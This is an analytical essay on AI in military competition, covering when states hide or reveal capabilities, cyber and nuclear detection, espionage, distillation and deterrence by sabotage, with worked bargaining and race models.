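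*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's army already trains troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an enemy's AI. This training is evidence of the army's intentions, but it doesn't show whether the deception would work. A decoy truck might pass for a real one during an hour of satellite surveillance, for example, but a month of surveillance might reveal that it never refuels.

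Finding a unit also doesn't reveal what it will do. Small Wars Journal (2025) quotes the military writers Mick Ryan and Peter Singer, who doubt that any system will detect "all human activities and intentions".

### Centralized against decentralized command

AI could plausibly centralize or decentralize command. A headquarters with a very capable model could read every report and direct each unit itself, or each drone or platoon could have its own model and need no orders.

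Burdette and colleagues think armies will still want mission command, a middle course in which senior leaders set the objective and local units decide how to reach it. According to ScienceBlog, they argue that command is limited mainly by who has which information, and that AI doesn't remove that limit.

Suppose headquarters orders a company to cross a river by nightfall. The company's drone shows that the bridge has collapsed, while headquarters knows that enemy tanks are heading for the only other crossing. The enemy is jamming their radios, so they can't share what they know, and better software at either end doesn't help much. The case for local decisions therefore depends on poor communications. It would be weaker against an enemy that cannot jam or destroy the links, because a central AI would then have most of the information.

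CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* puts more weight on speed. It argues that the US staff system, which dates from Napoleon's time, is too slow, and that AI can cut the time some decisions take from days to minutes. It recommends smaller staffs, partly because Chinese cyber and missile attacks could disable large central ones.

Mission command also requires leaders to trust their subordinates. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future ...* (2026) finds that some Chinese military researchers want to adopt it, but that it conflicts with Beijing's preference for central political control. China could therefore find mission command hard to copy even with access to everything the US Army publishes about it.

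### Cyber offense against cyber defense

Attackers currently have an advantage because they need to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect all of it. AI could reduce this advantage by finding flaws before anyone installs the software. It can also monitor networks faster and on a larger scale than human defenders. Burdette and colleagues therefore expect military networks to become more resilient in the long term, although attackers will always be able to get into some of them.

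Defenders could improve a great deal and still lose for a while, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a network has 1,000 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one in a given month. The attacker is almost certain to get in. If the defender's AI removes 99% of the flaws, ten remain, and the attacker's chance of getting in drops to 40%. But if the attacker also uses AI and now has a 20% chance of finding each flaw, the chance of getting in rises to 89%. The defender would have to get down to two flaws to bring it below 40%.

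Attackers may well benefit from AI first. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of experts is the main reason past cyberattacks have not achieved strategic results, and that AI eases this shortage. An early advantage for attackers is compatible with the RAND finding, because armies will use old software for years after AI can write better code. The defender's AI is also a new target, since an attacker who takes over the program that monitors a network can see and do whatever that program can.

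Danzig calls the first mover's advantage "significant but perishable" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. A state that moves first can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them, or plant hidden access in an enemy's systems and use it later as a threat. Only the hidden access loses its value if the enemy learns of it.

### Which advantages depend on secrecy

The same distinction applies to the other contests.

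| Advantage | What a rival can do after learning of it | Does it depend on secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an enemy network | Patch the flaw and remove the intruder | Almost entirely |
| A deception plan | Ignore the decoys | Almost entirely |
| A method of detecting hidden forces | Suppress or fake the signals it uses | Largely |
| Large numbers of drones | Build drones or defenses of its own | No |
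| Computing capacity | Build more, or attack the data centers | No |
| Mission command | Retrain its officers and trust them more | No |
| Software with few flaws | Improve its own software | No |

How much a leak weakens a detection method depends largely on how specific the leak is. An army that learns the enemy finds its launchers by following fuel trucks can send fuel trucks into empty forests, while one that learns only that the enemy uses AI has to guess which signals to hide. But the Chinese training suggests that armies take general precautions without waiting for a leak, so a detection method can lose some of its value even if it stays secret.

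An advantage that survives disclosure can still be short-lived, as with drones in Ukraine, where CNAS (2024) found that each side quickly copied the other. Computing capacity is harder to copy. RAND's Matan Chorev says in an interview in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that emerging powers lack the combination of chips, money, talent and energy that frontier AI requires. But the Atlantic Council points out that an enemy can attack computing infrastructure with cyberattacks, explosives or electromagnetic weapons. A state may therefore disclose how much computing power it has and still hide which buildings its army depends on.

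The RAND researchers advise the United States to use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Of these, only deception needs much secrecy. They also warn against counting on an unassailable first-mover advantage, and recommend investing in advantages that would last against an adaptive enemy. If they are right, the larger military benefits of AI give states only a modest reason to hide what they have.

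The benefits may also arrive slowly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) questions whether the US military can transform itself with AI in the near future.

### Nuclear forces that rely on hiding

The most serious objection to that conclusion concerns nuclear weapons. Several states protect their nuclear missiles by hiding them on trucks or in submarines. If a state could use AI to find all of an enemy's missiles, it might be able to attack without fear of retaliation, and it would have a strong reason to keep the method secret.

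*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes how reliable detection could make states less confident that their mobile missiles would survive an attack. Some experts also think networks of uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles could threaten missile submarines. But the information would have to be accurate, cover every target, and arrive in time to guide a strike.

Arriving in time is especially hard at sea. If an underwater drone detects a submarine moving at 10 kilometers per hour and then loses it, ten hours later the submarine could be anywhere in a circle of about 31,000 square kilometers. If each drone can hear a submarine 5 kilometers away, the searchers need about 400 drones to cover that circle, and they have to do this for every submarine at once. Better AI could help by predicting where the submarine will go or picking out fainter sounds. If it doubled each drone's detection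 range, 100 drones would be enough.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* adds that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could deter an attack. How low that probability gets depends on the size of the force, assuming that each launcher's fate is independent of the others:

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |
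| 10 | 99% | 10% |

A 39% risk of losing a city would deter almost any government. A 10% risk probably would too in peacetime, but perhaps not if the government thought the other side was about to attack anyway. Better detection is therefore most dangerous for states with small arsenals.

In reality the launchers' chances of survival would not be independent, because the attacker would probably use the same detection method on all of them. If the defender had secretly discovered the method and learned to fool it, most of the launchers could survive. The attacker cannot rule this out, since a defender who knew about the method would have good reason to hide that knowledge, so the secrecy that makes the attack possible also makes its result harder to predict.

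An attacker could also try to prevent the missiles from launching. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the US military is bringing AI into "left of launch" work, which means predicting a launch and disabling the weapons or their control systems beforehand. When this work relies on access to enemy networks, it depends on secrecy, as any cyber weapon does.

States can protect their command systems as well as their missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) recall in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that the Soviet Union built an automated system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, to ensure it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. AI can also help defend command systems. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the United States has made little use of AI in its nuclear operations so far, but that some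 of that use helps secure command networks.

This work gives good reasons to think that finding a whole nuclear force with AI would remain very hard, and none of it shows that this can be done today. But a government that fears detection might take steps such as building more missiles or automating their launch long before anyone can find its whole force. Schwartz and Horowitz note that two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, already want the United States to have a Dead Hand of its own.

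## Models of when a state hides a military capability

A government that worries about its hidden missiles cannot trust its rival to say how many it can find. The rival might claim a detection method it lacks or deny one it has. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows how such secrets and lies can lead two rational governments into a war that both would have avoided if they had known the truth.

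### How a secret can cause a war

Fearon argues that because war is costly, two states that knew its likely outcome could both gain by agreeing to a settlement that reflected it. In his example, two states have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each state on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

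More generally, let p be the chance that state A would win a war against state B, and let cA and cB be each side's cost of fighting as a share of what is at stake. A prefers a deal to war if A gets more than p − cA, and B prefers a deal to war if A gets less than p + cB. The deals between these two limits make up the bargaining range. Because both costs are positive, the range exists as long as the states don't enjoy gambling and can either divide what is in dispute or pay each other for it.

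But the states may be unable to find a split they both prefer to war if they disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can give both $80. Fearon accepts that patriotism or the complexity of war can mislead leaders. Fully rational leaders with the same information, however, would reach the same estimate of who would win. If such leaders disagree, at least one state must have private information, meaning knowledge about its own strength or intentions that the other lacks.

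A secret weapon can have this effect even if its owner makes no mistake. Suppose A has a hidden cyber weapon that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 95%. A now expects $75 from fighting and will not accept less. B doesn't know about the weapon, so it still thinks the odds are even and will not accept less than $30. Together they want at least $105, but there is only $100 to divide, so they fight. If B had known about the weapon, it would have expected to lose $15 by fighting and would have accepted $20, leaving A with $80, and both would have been better off than they were fighting.

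A cannot easily prevent this war by telling B about the weapon. A weak state would also get a better deal by claiming to have one, so B has little reason to believe the claim.

Private information does not always lead to war. If the weapon raised A's chance of winning only to 80%, A would settle for anything over $60, and B might happen to offer that much. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin landed heads.

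Fearon's other main cause of war is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot convince others that it will keep a deal. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both causes to a race for superintelligence and treats commitment problems as the greater danger. Revealing current weapons would not solve commitment problems, because the weaker state fears what the stronger one will do later.

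### When the owner can afford to reveal

Some weapons stop working once the enemy knows about them, which gives their owners a further reason to keep them secret. But a hidden weapon can't deter anyone in peacetime. Long (2016) calls this the Doomsday Machine problem, after the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but doesn't tell the Americans. Green and Long (2017) point out that keeping the machine secret was a blunder, because it would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it. The owner of a cyber weapon faces a real dilemma, because revealing the weapon can stop it from working.

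Many scholars thought a state should nearly always keep a military capability secret. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, for example, saw little use in revealing a new capability that would have more effect as a surprise in war. Green and Long (2020) partly disagree. In *Conceal or Reveal*, they argue that the political gain from revealing a capability can be worth the military loss in a long peacetime rivalry, and that this is more likely under two conditions.

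One condition is that the capability "can potentially be duplicated", in the words of the article's official summary. This means that the owner can replace it, not that a rival can copy it. For example, an agency with three separate ways into an air-defense network can lose one and still get in through the others. In International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast about the article, Long describes this as a question of how unique the capability is among everything the owner has.

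The other condition is that the rival would be slow or unable to respond. A software company can fix a few lines of code in days, but a navy that learns its submarines are too noisy may need many years to build quieter ones.

| | Rival can counter it quickly | Rival would need years |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner has no substitute** | Hide | Depends on the case |
| **Owner has substitutes** | Depends on the case | Reveal |

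Green and Long tested the theory on American submarine hunting in the Cold War, which the United States hid in the 1960s and discussed much more openly in the 1980s, when it thought the Soviets would struggle to respond. The case fits the theory, but it covers only one country and one field.

In the podcast, Long also distinguishes between peacetime, crisis and major war. In a major war, a state uses the capabilities it has. In a crisis, it might reveal a capability to make the rival back down, but the rival can repair the weakness it exploits and reopen the dispute two years later. Revealing it therefore does little good unless the state can turn the rival's retreat into a lasting settlement. Long thinks revealing a capability is most useful in peacetime, when it can influence which weapons a rival decides to build.

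The US government has accepted the basic trade-off. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that "we will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." But someone has to weigh deterrence against war-fighting advantage. Green and Long report that very few American officials know about the secret programs of both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and that those who do are usually senior and very busy. Some capabilities may therefore stay hidden because nobody with enough access has considered whether to reveal them.

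### Objections from copying and practice

In *Correspondence* (2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog respond to Green and Long by raising the risk of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states, and Green and Long reply. A rival that cannot counter a capability may still be able to copy it. This risk is greatest where the theory most favors revealing, because every rival would like to own a weapon that is hard to counter. Long said in the podcast the following year that he did not regard the two conditions as a complete list, so copying could be a third.

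Holmes (2020) makes two other criticisms in *Article Review 145*. He thinks that states rarely have to choose between hiding a capability and revealing it, because they can show what a weapon does without showing how it works. For instance, a navy could demonstrate that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical data secret. He also warns that a weapon may perform badly in war if its users have never practiced with it under realistic conditions.

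### Revealing a capability in a crisis

Jensen and colleagues are more optimistic than Long about what a state can gain by revealing a capability in a crisis. Their formal model has two states, an aggressor and a defender, in a long competition that both regard as zero-sum, meaning that whatever one gains the other loses. Neither knows the other's full strength, and each revises its estimate after it sees a new weapon or uncovers a secret. They find three situations in which a state should reveal a secret capability:

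- **To substitute for force.** One state is much stronger than its rival realizes. By showing a new weapon, it corrects the rival's estimate without a more dangerous display such as sending a fleet. Jensen and colleagues give the example of China in a standoff with the Philippines in the South China Sea. This works only if the rival notices the weapon and understands what it means.
- **To reduce risk.** The two states are about equally strong, but the rival's leaders think they are losing and have started to gamble. If China surrounded Taiwan with ships because of economic trouble or a power struggle at home, the United States could show a hidden weapon to remind Chinese leaders what a war might cost them.
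- **To compensate for weakness.** A state has done badly in another war, so its rivals have lowered their estimate of its strength. Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to show off new weapons for this reason after its losses in Ukraine.

Another war can affect whether a state reveals a capability, depending on what the state learns about its rival. Chinese leaders have little need to reveal anything if they judge the US military by its trouble with drones in the Middle East, but they have more reason to show a new weapon if they judge it by how well it helped stop Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. A state can also try to damage its rival's reputation without giving away secrets. When a Houthi missile fired at Israel got past American destroyers in September 2024, social media accounts publicized the failure in Arabic. Jensen and colleagues think these accounts were probably linked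 to the Chinese Communist Party.

Revealing a weapon to reduce risk may not work against leaders who are gambling to stay in power, because news about the military balance may not change their minds. Jensen and colleagues accept that the United States would need very good intelligence about politics in Beijing to know whether such news would sway China's leaders. A humiliated army that reveals new weapons to compensate for weakness may not impress a rival that knows its motive. The crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea are hypothetical, so they illustrate the model without testing it.

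### A worked example

A short calculation shows how these considerations fit together. The formula and numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from these studies.

A state has a secret capability that would be worth V = 100 in a war, and the chance of war is w = 0.1. If the state reveals the capability, it has a chance b = 0.5 of gaining a peacetime benefit B = 10, such as a concession from its rival. The rival manages to counter the capability before a war with probability c if the state reveals it, and with probability d if the state hides it. The expected values are:

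Hide: w(1 − d)V

Reveal: bB + w(1 − c)V

Revealing is better when the expected peacetime benefit, bB, is greater than w(c − d)V, the expected wartime loss from giving the rival a better chance to respond. Here bB is 5.

| Situation | c | d | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to counter once known, hard to discover | 0.9 | 0.2 | 5 | 7 | Hide |
| Easy to counter once known, likely to be discovered anyway | 0.9 | 0.6 | 5 | 3 | Reveal |
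| Hard to counter even when known | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | Reveal |

Whether a state hides a capability depends on the gap between c and d, because a state loses little by revealing something its rival would probably have discovered anyway.

The substitutes that Green and Long discuss lower V. If the state has another way to achieve 70 of the 100, it loses only 30 when it loses the capability. The expected loss in the top row then falls from 7 to 2.1, and the state should reveal.

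A crisis raises the chance of war, w. If w doubles to 0.2, the losses become 14, 6 and 2, so the state should hide the capability in the first two situations and reveal it only in the last. But the benefit of revealing, B, may also be larger in a crisis. If revealing the capability might prevent a war, B could be 30. The expected benefit would then be 15, enough to justify revealing even in the first situation. Long differs from Jensen and colleagues on how large B is. If the rival will return in two years with its weakness repaired, B is much smaller than it looks during the crisis.

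Copying can also reverse the result. In the bottom row, revealing is better by 4. If it also made the rival 20 percentage points more likely to copy the capability, and the owner would lose 25 from a copy, the expected loss from copying would be 5 and the state should hide the capability. Holmes's point about practice favors revealing. In the top row, revealing becomes better if secrecy makes the weapon more than a quarter less effective because nobody has trained with it.

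The calculation also shows why intelligence agencies are usually more secretive than armies. A way to read a rival's messages is useful every day, not only in war, so its w is close to 1. In the top row, the expected loss would be 70 against the same benefit of 5. The peacetime benefit can even come from hiding itself. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models a cyberattack inspired by Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program. The attacker secretly distorts the rival's picture of its own progress, making the rival less sure its program can succeed. The attack has to stay secret because a rival that knew about it could allow for the distortion.

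### Software flaws, computing capacity and a rival's own AI

A flaw that AI has found in enemy software usually belongs in the top row, and so does a method of detecting hidden missiles if the enemy could learn to fool it. In the model, a state does better to hide both capabilities.

Computing capacity is closer to the bottom row, because a rival can match it only slowly. It is also hard to hide, because satellites can see the large buildings that house it. A state might therefore show off its computing capacity to convince a rival that it cannot win a long competition.

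A state may want to show some parts of an AI weapon and hide others. A fleet of autonomous drones is easy to display, but an article in Global Security Review argues that it deters an enemy only if the drones' code and algorithms stay secret until the state deploys them. An enemy with the code could look for situations in which the drones make mistakes. Keeping the software secret may be difficult when private companies develop it, because they need publicity to attract investors. An article in War on the Rocks warns that the companies' videos, public tests and performance data help China estimate what American systems can do.

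A rival can use AI to search its own software for flaws. If this raises d from 0.2 to 0.6, the state moves from the top row of the table to the middle one and should now reveal the capability. The capability's expected wartime value while hidden also falls from 8 to 4, because the rival is more likely to have fixed the flaw before a war begins.

But the rival's AI may also make repairs faster. Suppose the state knows of a weakness that would once have taken the rival years to fix, as in the bottom row. If AI lets the rival fix it in weeks, c might rise from 0.3 to 0.9 while d stays at 0.2, and the state should switch from revealing to hiding. Faster repair therefore favors secrecy, but this effect could be offset if the rival's AI is also good at finding unknown weaknesses, which favors openness. The gap between c and d could then stay the same.

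The state's AI can also help it hide things. Allison and Herzog's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* simulates secret nuclear programs. It subtracts the world's ability to detect a program from a state's ability to conceal it, and hiding becomes likely to succeed when the result is above zero. Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20, so the result starts at −30. The simulation assumes that concealment improves quickly at first, as companies release better AI, and more slowly later, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis has exposed a failure. If concealment improves fast enough, the chance of detection could fall for long periods. The simulation shows that better AI does not always make secrets easier to find, though it is not a forecast.

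### Proving an AI capability without giving it away

A state gains from revealing a capability only if its rival believes it. Holmes quotes a formula from Henry Kissinger in which deterrence equals capability multiplied by will and by the rival's belief in both. If the rival believes in neither, deterrence is zero, however good the capability is.

Ships and missiles are at least visible. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships, with weapons crowded onto their decks, looked more impressive than American ships that carried better missiles out of sight. An AI model has no comparable outward appearance, and Brundage warned that observers may not be able to tell from outside a data center whether its work is military.

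The simplest way to reveal a capability is to tell the rival about it. Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) model cyber deterrence on the assumption that a defender can only make claims of this kind, because it cannot safely show what it would use to retaliate. The attacker in their model does not know how strong the defender is, and the defender cannot always tell who attacked it. A weak defender has the same reason to claim strength as a strong one, so the attacker may learn very little from the claim alone.

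The state could instead try to demonstrate its ability by telling its rival about three serious flaws that its AI has found. A state with 100 such flaws would lose 3% of its stock this way, while a state with only three would lose everything, so the disclosure is some evidence of a large stock. But the rival cannot confirm that the other 97 exist, or tell whether the state found the three with AI, found them with human researchers or bought them. A state with only three flaws might also disclose them all in a crisis if the bluff could save it from a war.

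Green and Long suggest showing a capability's effect while hiding its mechanism, possibly with some deception about how it works. This suits many physical weapons better than it suits software flaws. After a missile test, the enemy knows how far the missile can fly but still has to find a way to stop it. If a state uses a software flaw to switch off its rival's radar for one minute, the rival learns which program to search and what kind of failure to look for. If this narrows the search from 10 million lines of code to 50,000, the rival's AI has 200 times less code to check. The state could cause a vaguer disruption, but the rival might then blame an ordinary fault.

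A test on a neutral target would probably give away less. The rival could choose a program that neither army uses and challenge the state to break into it by the next morning. A success would show the AI's speed and skill without exposing any flaw in the radar network. But it would not prove that the AI could get into a military network with better defenses and no connection to the internet, and it would give the rival a reason to improve the defenses of its own military networks.

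The most convincing proof would be to let the rival's experts examine the system. *Dual Use Deception*, an article about arms control, finds that states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections when a technology's military and civilian forms look alike, as they often do with AI. Inspectors might have to run the model and see what the military uses it for, which could show them how to defeat it. If they could run it often enough, they might collect the outputs to train a copy, the shortcut for followers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum described.

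Good planning is even harder to prove. A state could invite its rival to a war game and win, but it would reveal how its AI plans, and the rival could prepare for that. The state might also have lost earlier games on purpose, or won this one by luck.

A state may find it just as hard to prove that it lacks a dangerous AI capability. If it opens one data center to inspectors, its rival can still suspect that the model is running in another.

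## Arguments about how long secrecy lasts and how rivals react

If an AI capability works only while it stays secret, its value depends on how long its owner can keep the secret. A rival may work out the secret independently or steal it. A rival that sees only part of a project may also guess at the rest, and some writers expect such suspicions to lead to sabotage or even war.

### Secrets that AI could uncover without spying

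Pruet and colleagues distinguish between social and technological secrets. A social secret is a fact about people, such as a cabinet's decision about a war plan. A technological secret is a fact about how the world works, such as an algorithm or a physical effect that makes a weapon possible.

AI could infer a social secret from people's behavior. Suppose analysts think it 10% likely that a neighboring government has secretly decided to attack. Their AI system studies ministers' travel, soldiers' leave and hospitals' orders for blood. It raises an alarm in 80% of cases where a government has decided to attack, and in 20% of cases where it has not. An alarm raises the probability from 10% to 31%. This is useful, but the analysts cannot confirm the decision without a spy or an actual attack. A government that knows about the system can also cancel leave at random to cause false alarms.

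AI can independently rediscover a technological secret, as civilian researchers did with public-key cryptography, which British intelligence had kept secret. The secret's owner cannot prevent this and may never learn of it. More than one developer can make the same discovery. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

One recent case has features of both kinds. US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects messages and digital signatures, use curves generated from published "seed" numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected it of choosing them to create a backdoor, a hidden way to break the encryption. People searching for the seeds' origin followed an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke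 phrase. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found their origin in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

What someone at the NSA did is a social secret, but it left a trace that a computer could check. If a given generator's starting point came from a clock that counted seconds, there would be only about 31.5 million possibilities in a year. A computer can try them all, and because a 160-bit seed has about 10^48 possible values, a match would almost certainly not be a coincidence. Few cabinet decisions leave such a trace, so the case is better evidence about technical records than about leaders' intentions.

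The US government keeps some information secret for a short time, some for 50 or 75 years, and the designs of weapons of mass destruction indefinitely. Pruet and colleagues ask whether this will remain possible but do not estimate how much AI will shorten these periods. The secrets that must last longest seem most at risk from rediscovery, because a weapon design has to stay secret despite every AI model built over the coming decades, whereas a troop movement stops mattering within days. Tests on today's models give little warning of what later ones could uncover.

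### What a rival can see from outside

AI may also create secrets that are unusually hard to notice, because a discovery made inside a data center changes nothing outside it. The project behind the discovery is easier to see. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States is unlikely to be able to hide an attempt to build superintelligence from China, because electricity use, construction, chip purchases and the movements of researchers would reveal it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also expects that satellites would easily spot a large government compound in the desert.

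Satellite images can show a data center, but not whether its latest training run failed or produced a model that can break into government networks across Europe. They also can't show the algorithms, which can matter as much as the chips. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner estimated that each year better algorithms let developers do about three times as much with the same chips. A country with two years of secret improvements could therefore do about ten times as much as a rival with identical data centers, and satellite images would not show the difference.

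Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that analysts cannot count AI the way they count aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore both expect to win a war, which is the danger Fearon described. One might also enter a crisis unaware that the other had already broken into its networks.

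Katzke and Futerman accept that an AI project would become harder to detect if its developers could spread training across many small sites, or if better algorithms let them train with far fewer chips.

### Espionage and distillation

Aschenbrenner wanted American AI laboratories secured before China made stealing from them a priority. He worried about the theft of model weights and algorithmic secrets. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies the file containing them gets the finished model without paying for the research. Algorithmic secrets are the methods for building the next model. He thought these needed protection years earlier than the weights of an AGI, because laboratories were already discovering them but had not yet built an AGI.

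The methods are also hard to guard. An employee could pass on many of them in a short conversation. Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands of people knew the most important ones, although only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He proposed data centers with no connection to outside networks, secure rooms for all researchers, strict vetting and constant monitoring of staff. A security expert he cited estimated that even after a crash security program by a private company, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that getting the risk below 10% would take something close to a government project.

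Security measures slow research. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States still gains more by keeping its secrets and working at 90% speed than by working at full speed and losing everything to theft. Whether the measures are worthwhile depends on how much would be stolen without them. Suppose American laboratories make 10 units of progress a year, and Chinese laboratories make 4 without stealing anything. If security measures stop all theft but slow American progress by 10%, the American lead grows by 9 − 4 = 5 units a year. Without the measures, the lead also grows by 5 if theft gives China 1 unit a year, and doesn't grow at all if theft lets China keep pace. The measures are therefore worthwhile only if they prevent the theft of more than 1 unit a year.

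Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. Outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether he was right, because a Chinese laboratory that matches an American result may have stolen the method, discovered it independently, or trained its own model on the American model's answers.

Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed US official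 who says the government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

Guards and secure rooms do little against distillation, because the follower learns from answers the developer sells. A more effective defense is to keep the best model private for a while. If a developer waits six months before releasing a model, and a follower then needs three months to distill it, the follower is at least nine months behind by this route. A state that wants to protect its lead therefore has a reason to keep models private even if they contain nothing of military value. But the developer then loses sales, and rivals are less sure what the state has.

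### Why suspicion can lead to attack

A state that is falling behind can wait or try to destroy the leader's project. Pruet and colleagues argue that waiting makes sense if AI brings its benefits gradually, since an attack would do the state more harm than it prevented. Attacking is more tempting if the leader is about to cross a threshold that quickly gives it a decisive advantage.

Let p be the follower's estimate of the chance that the leader will soon gain such an advantage, and suppose the follower would lose 100 if that happened. An attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project, but the follower loses 20 by attacking, including the harm from the leader's retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if 0.5 × p × 100 is more than 20, or p is above 40%. If the leader is open about a modest project, p might be 10%, and the follower waits. If the leader stops disclosing its work and p rises to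 50%, the follower attacks, even if the project is making no progress.

But secrecy can also prevent an attack. If the follower doesn't know which buildings matter, its chance of stopping the project might fall to 20%. An attack would then not be worthwhile even if the follower were certain of the threat. So a leader may be safer hiding the project's location than its progress.

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for a state that races to build superintelligence. If rivals can steal its work, they keep pace and it gains little, but if they can't, they may attack. Tight security also makes an attack easier, because it concentrates the work in a few places. The state could avoid a serious risk of war if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race. Rivals might also hold off from attacking if they expected to win the race themselves, but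 the race would have to be so close that nobody had time to make the AI safe. The argument depends on superintelligence giving a decisive military advantage, which Fearon and others doubt.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered a preventive attack to cripple China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but never launched one. Rendall and colleagues see reasons for similar restraint toward a rival's AI project now. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an accelerating pace, and they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

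A company's silence can also alarm a foreign government. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) cite research showing that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as part of American state power. If such a laboratory stops publishing for commercial reasons, those researchers may conclude that the US government is hiding a weapon.

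### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state that tries to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to disable the project first. They believe that this already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they set out how an attack might escalate:

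1. Spies read the developers' messages and get into their facilities.
2. Saboteurs secretly corrupt the training or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack the data center's cooling system or power supply.
4. Missiles hit the data center.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centers, or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Defending against all this would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a huge data center would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders could still sabotage a buried data center.

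MAIM works only if rivals can see enough of each other's projects to tell which ones are dangerous. Each side must also know that the other is watching and willing to act. The theory therefore supports openness about large AI projects, but not about the means of sabotage, many of which stop working once a rival knows about them.

Secret sabotage may also be a poor deterrent, since a developer who mistakes it for an ordinary failure will try again. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, which makes sabotage easy to disguise.

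Unlike a nuclear strike, which is unmistakable, progress toward AI dominance may look like ordinary product development, so a rival could easily sabotage the wrong data center. Patell and Guest note that experts differ greatly on how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a RAND team led by Zachary Burdette at the low end.

### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the choice between racing and restraint. Two countries each choose between baseline development and accelerated development, which puts less effort into reducing risk, without seeing the other's choice. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country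 still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI.

A country that accelerates while its rival does not gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of coming first, and loses c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so that the gain is 16. The country's expected payoffs are then:

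| Country's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 66 | 46 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

If c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both get 50 when mutual restraint would have given them 60. If c is 30, each country does best by matching its rival, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable outcomes, as in a coordination game.

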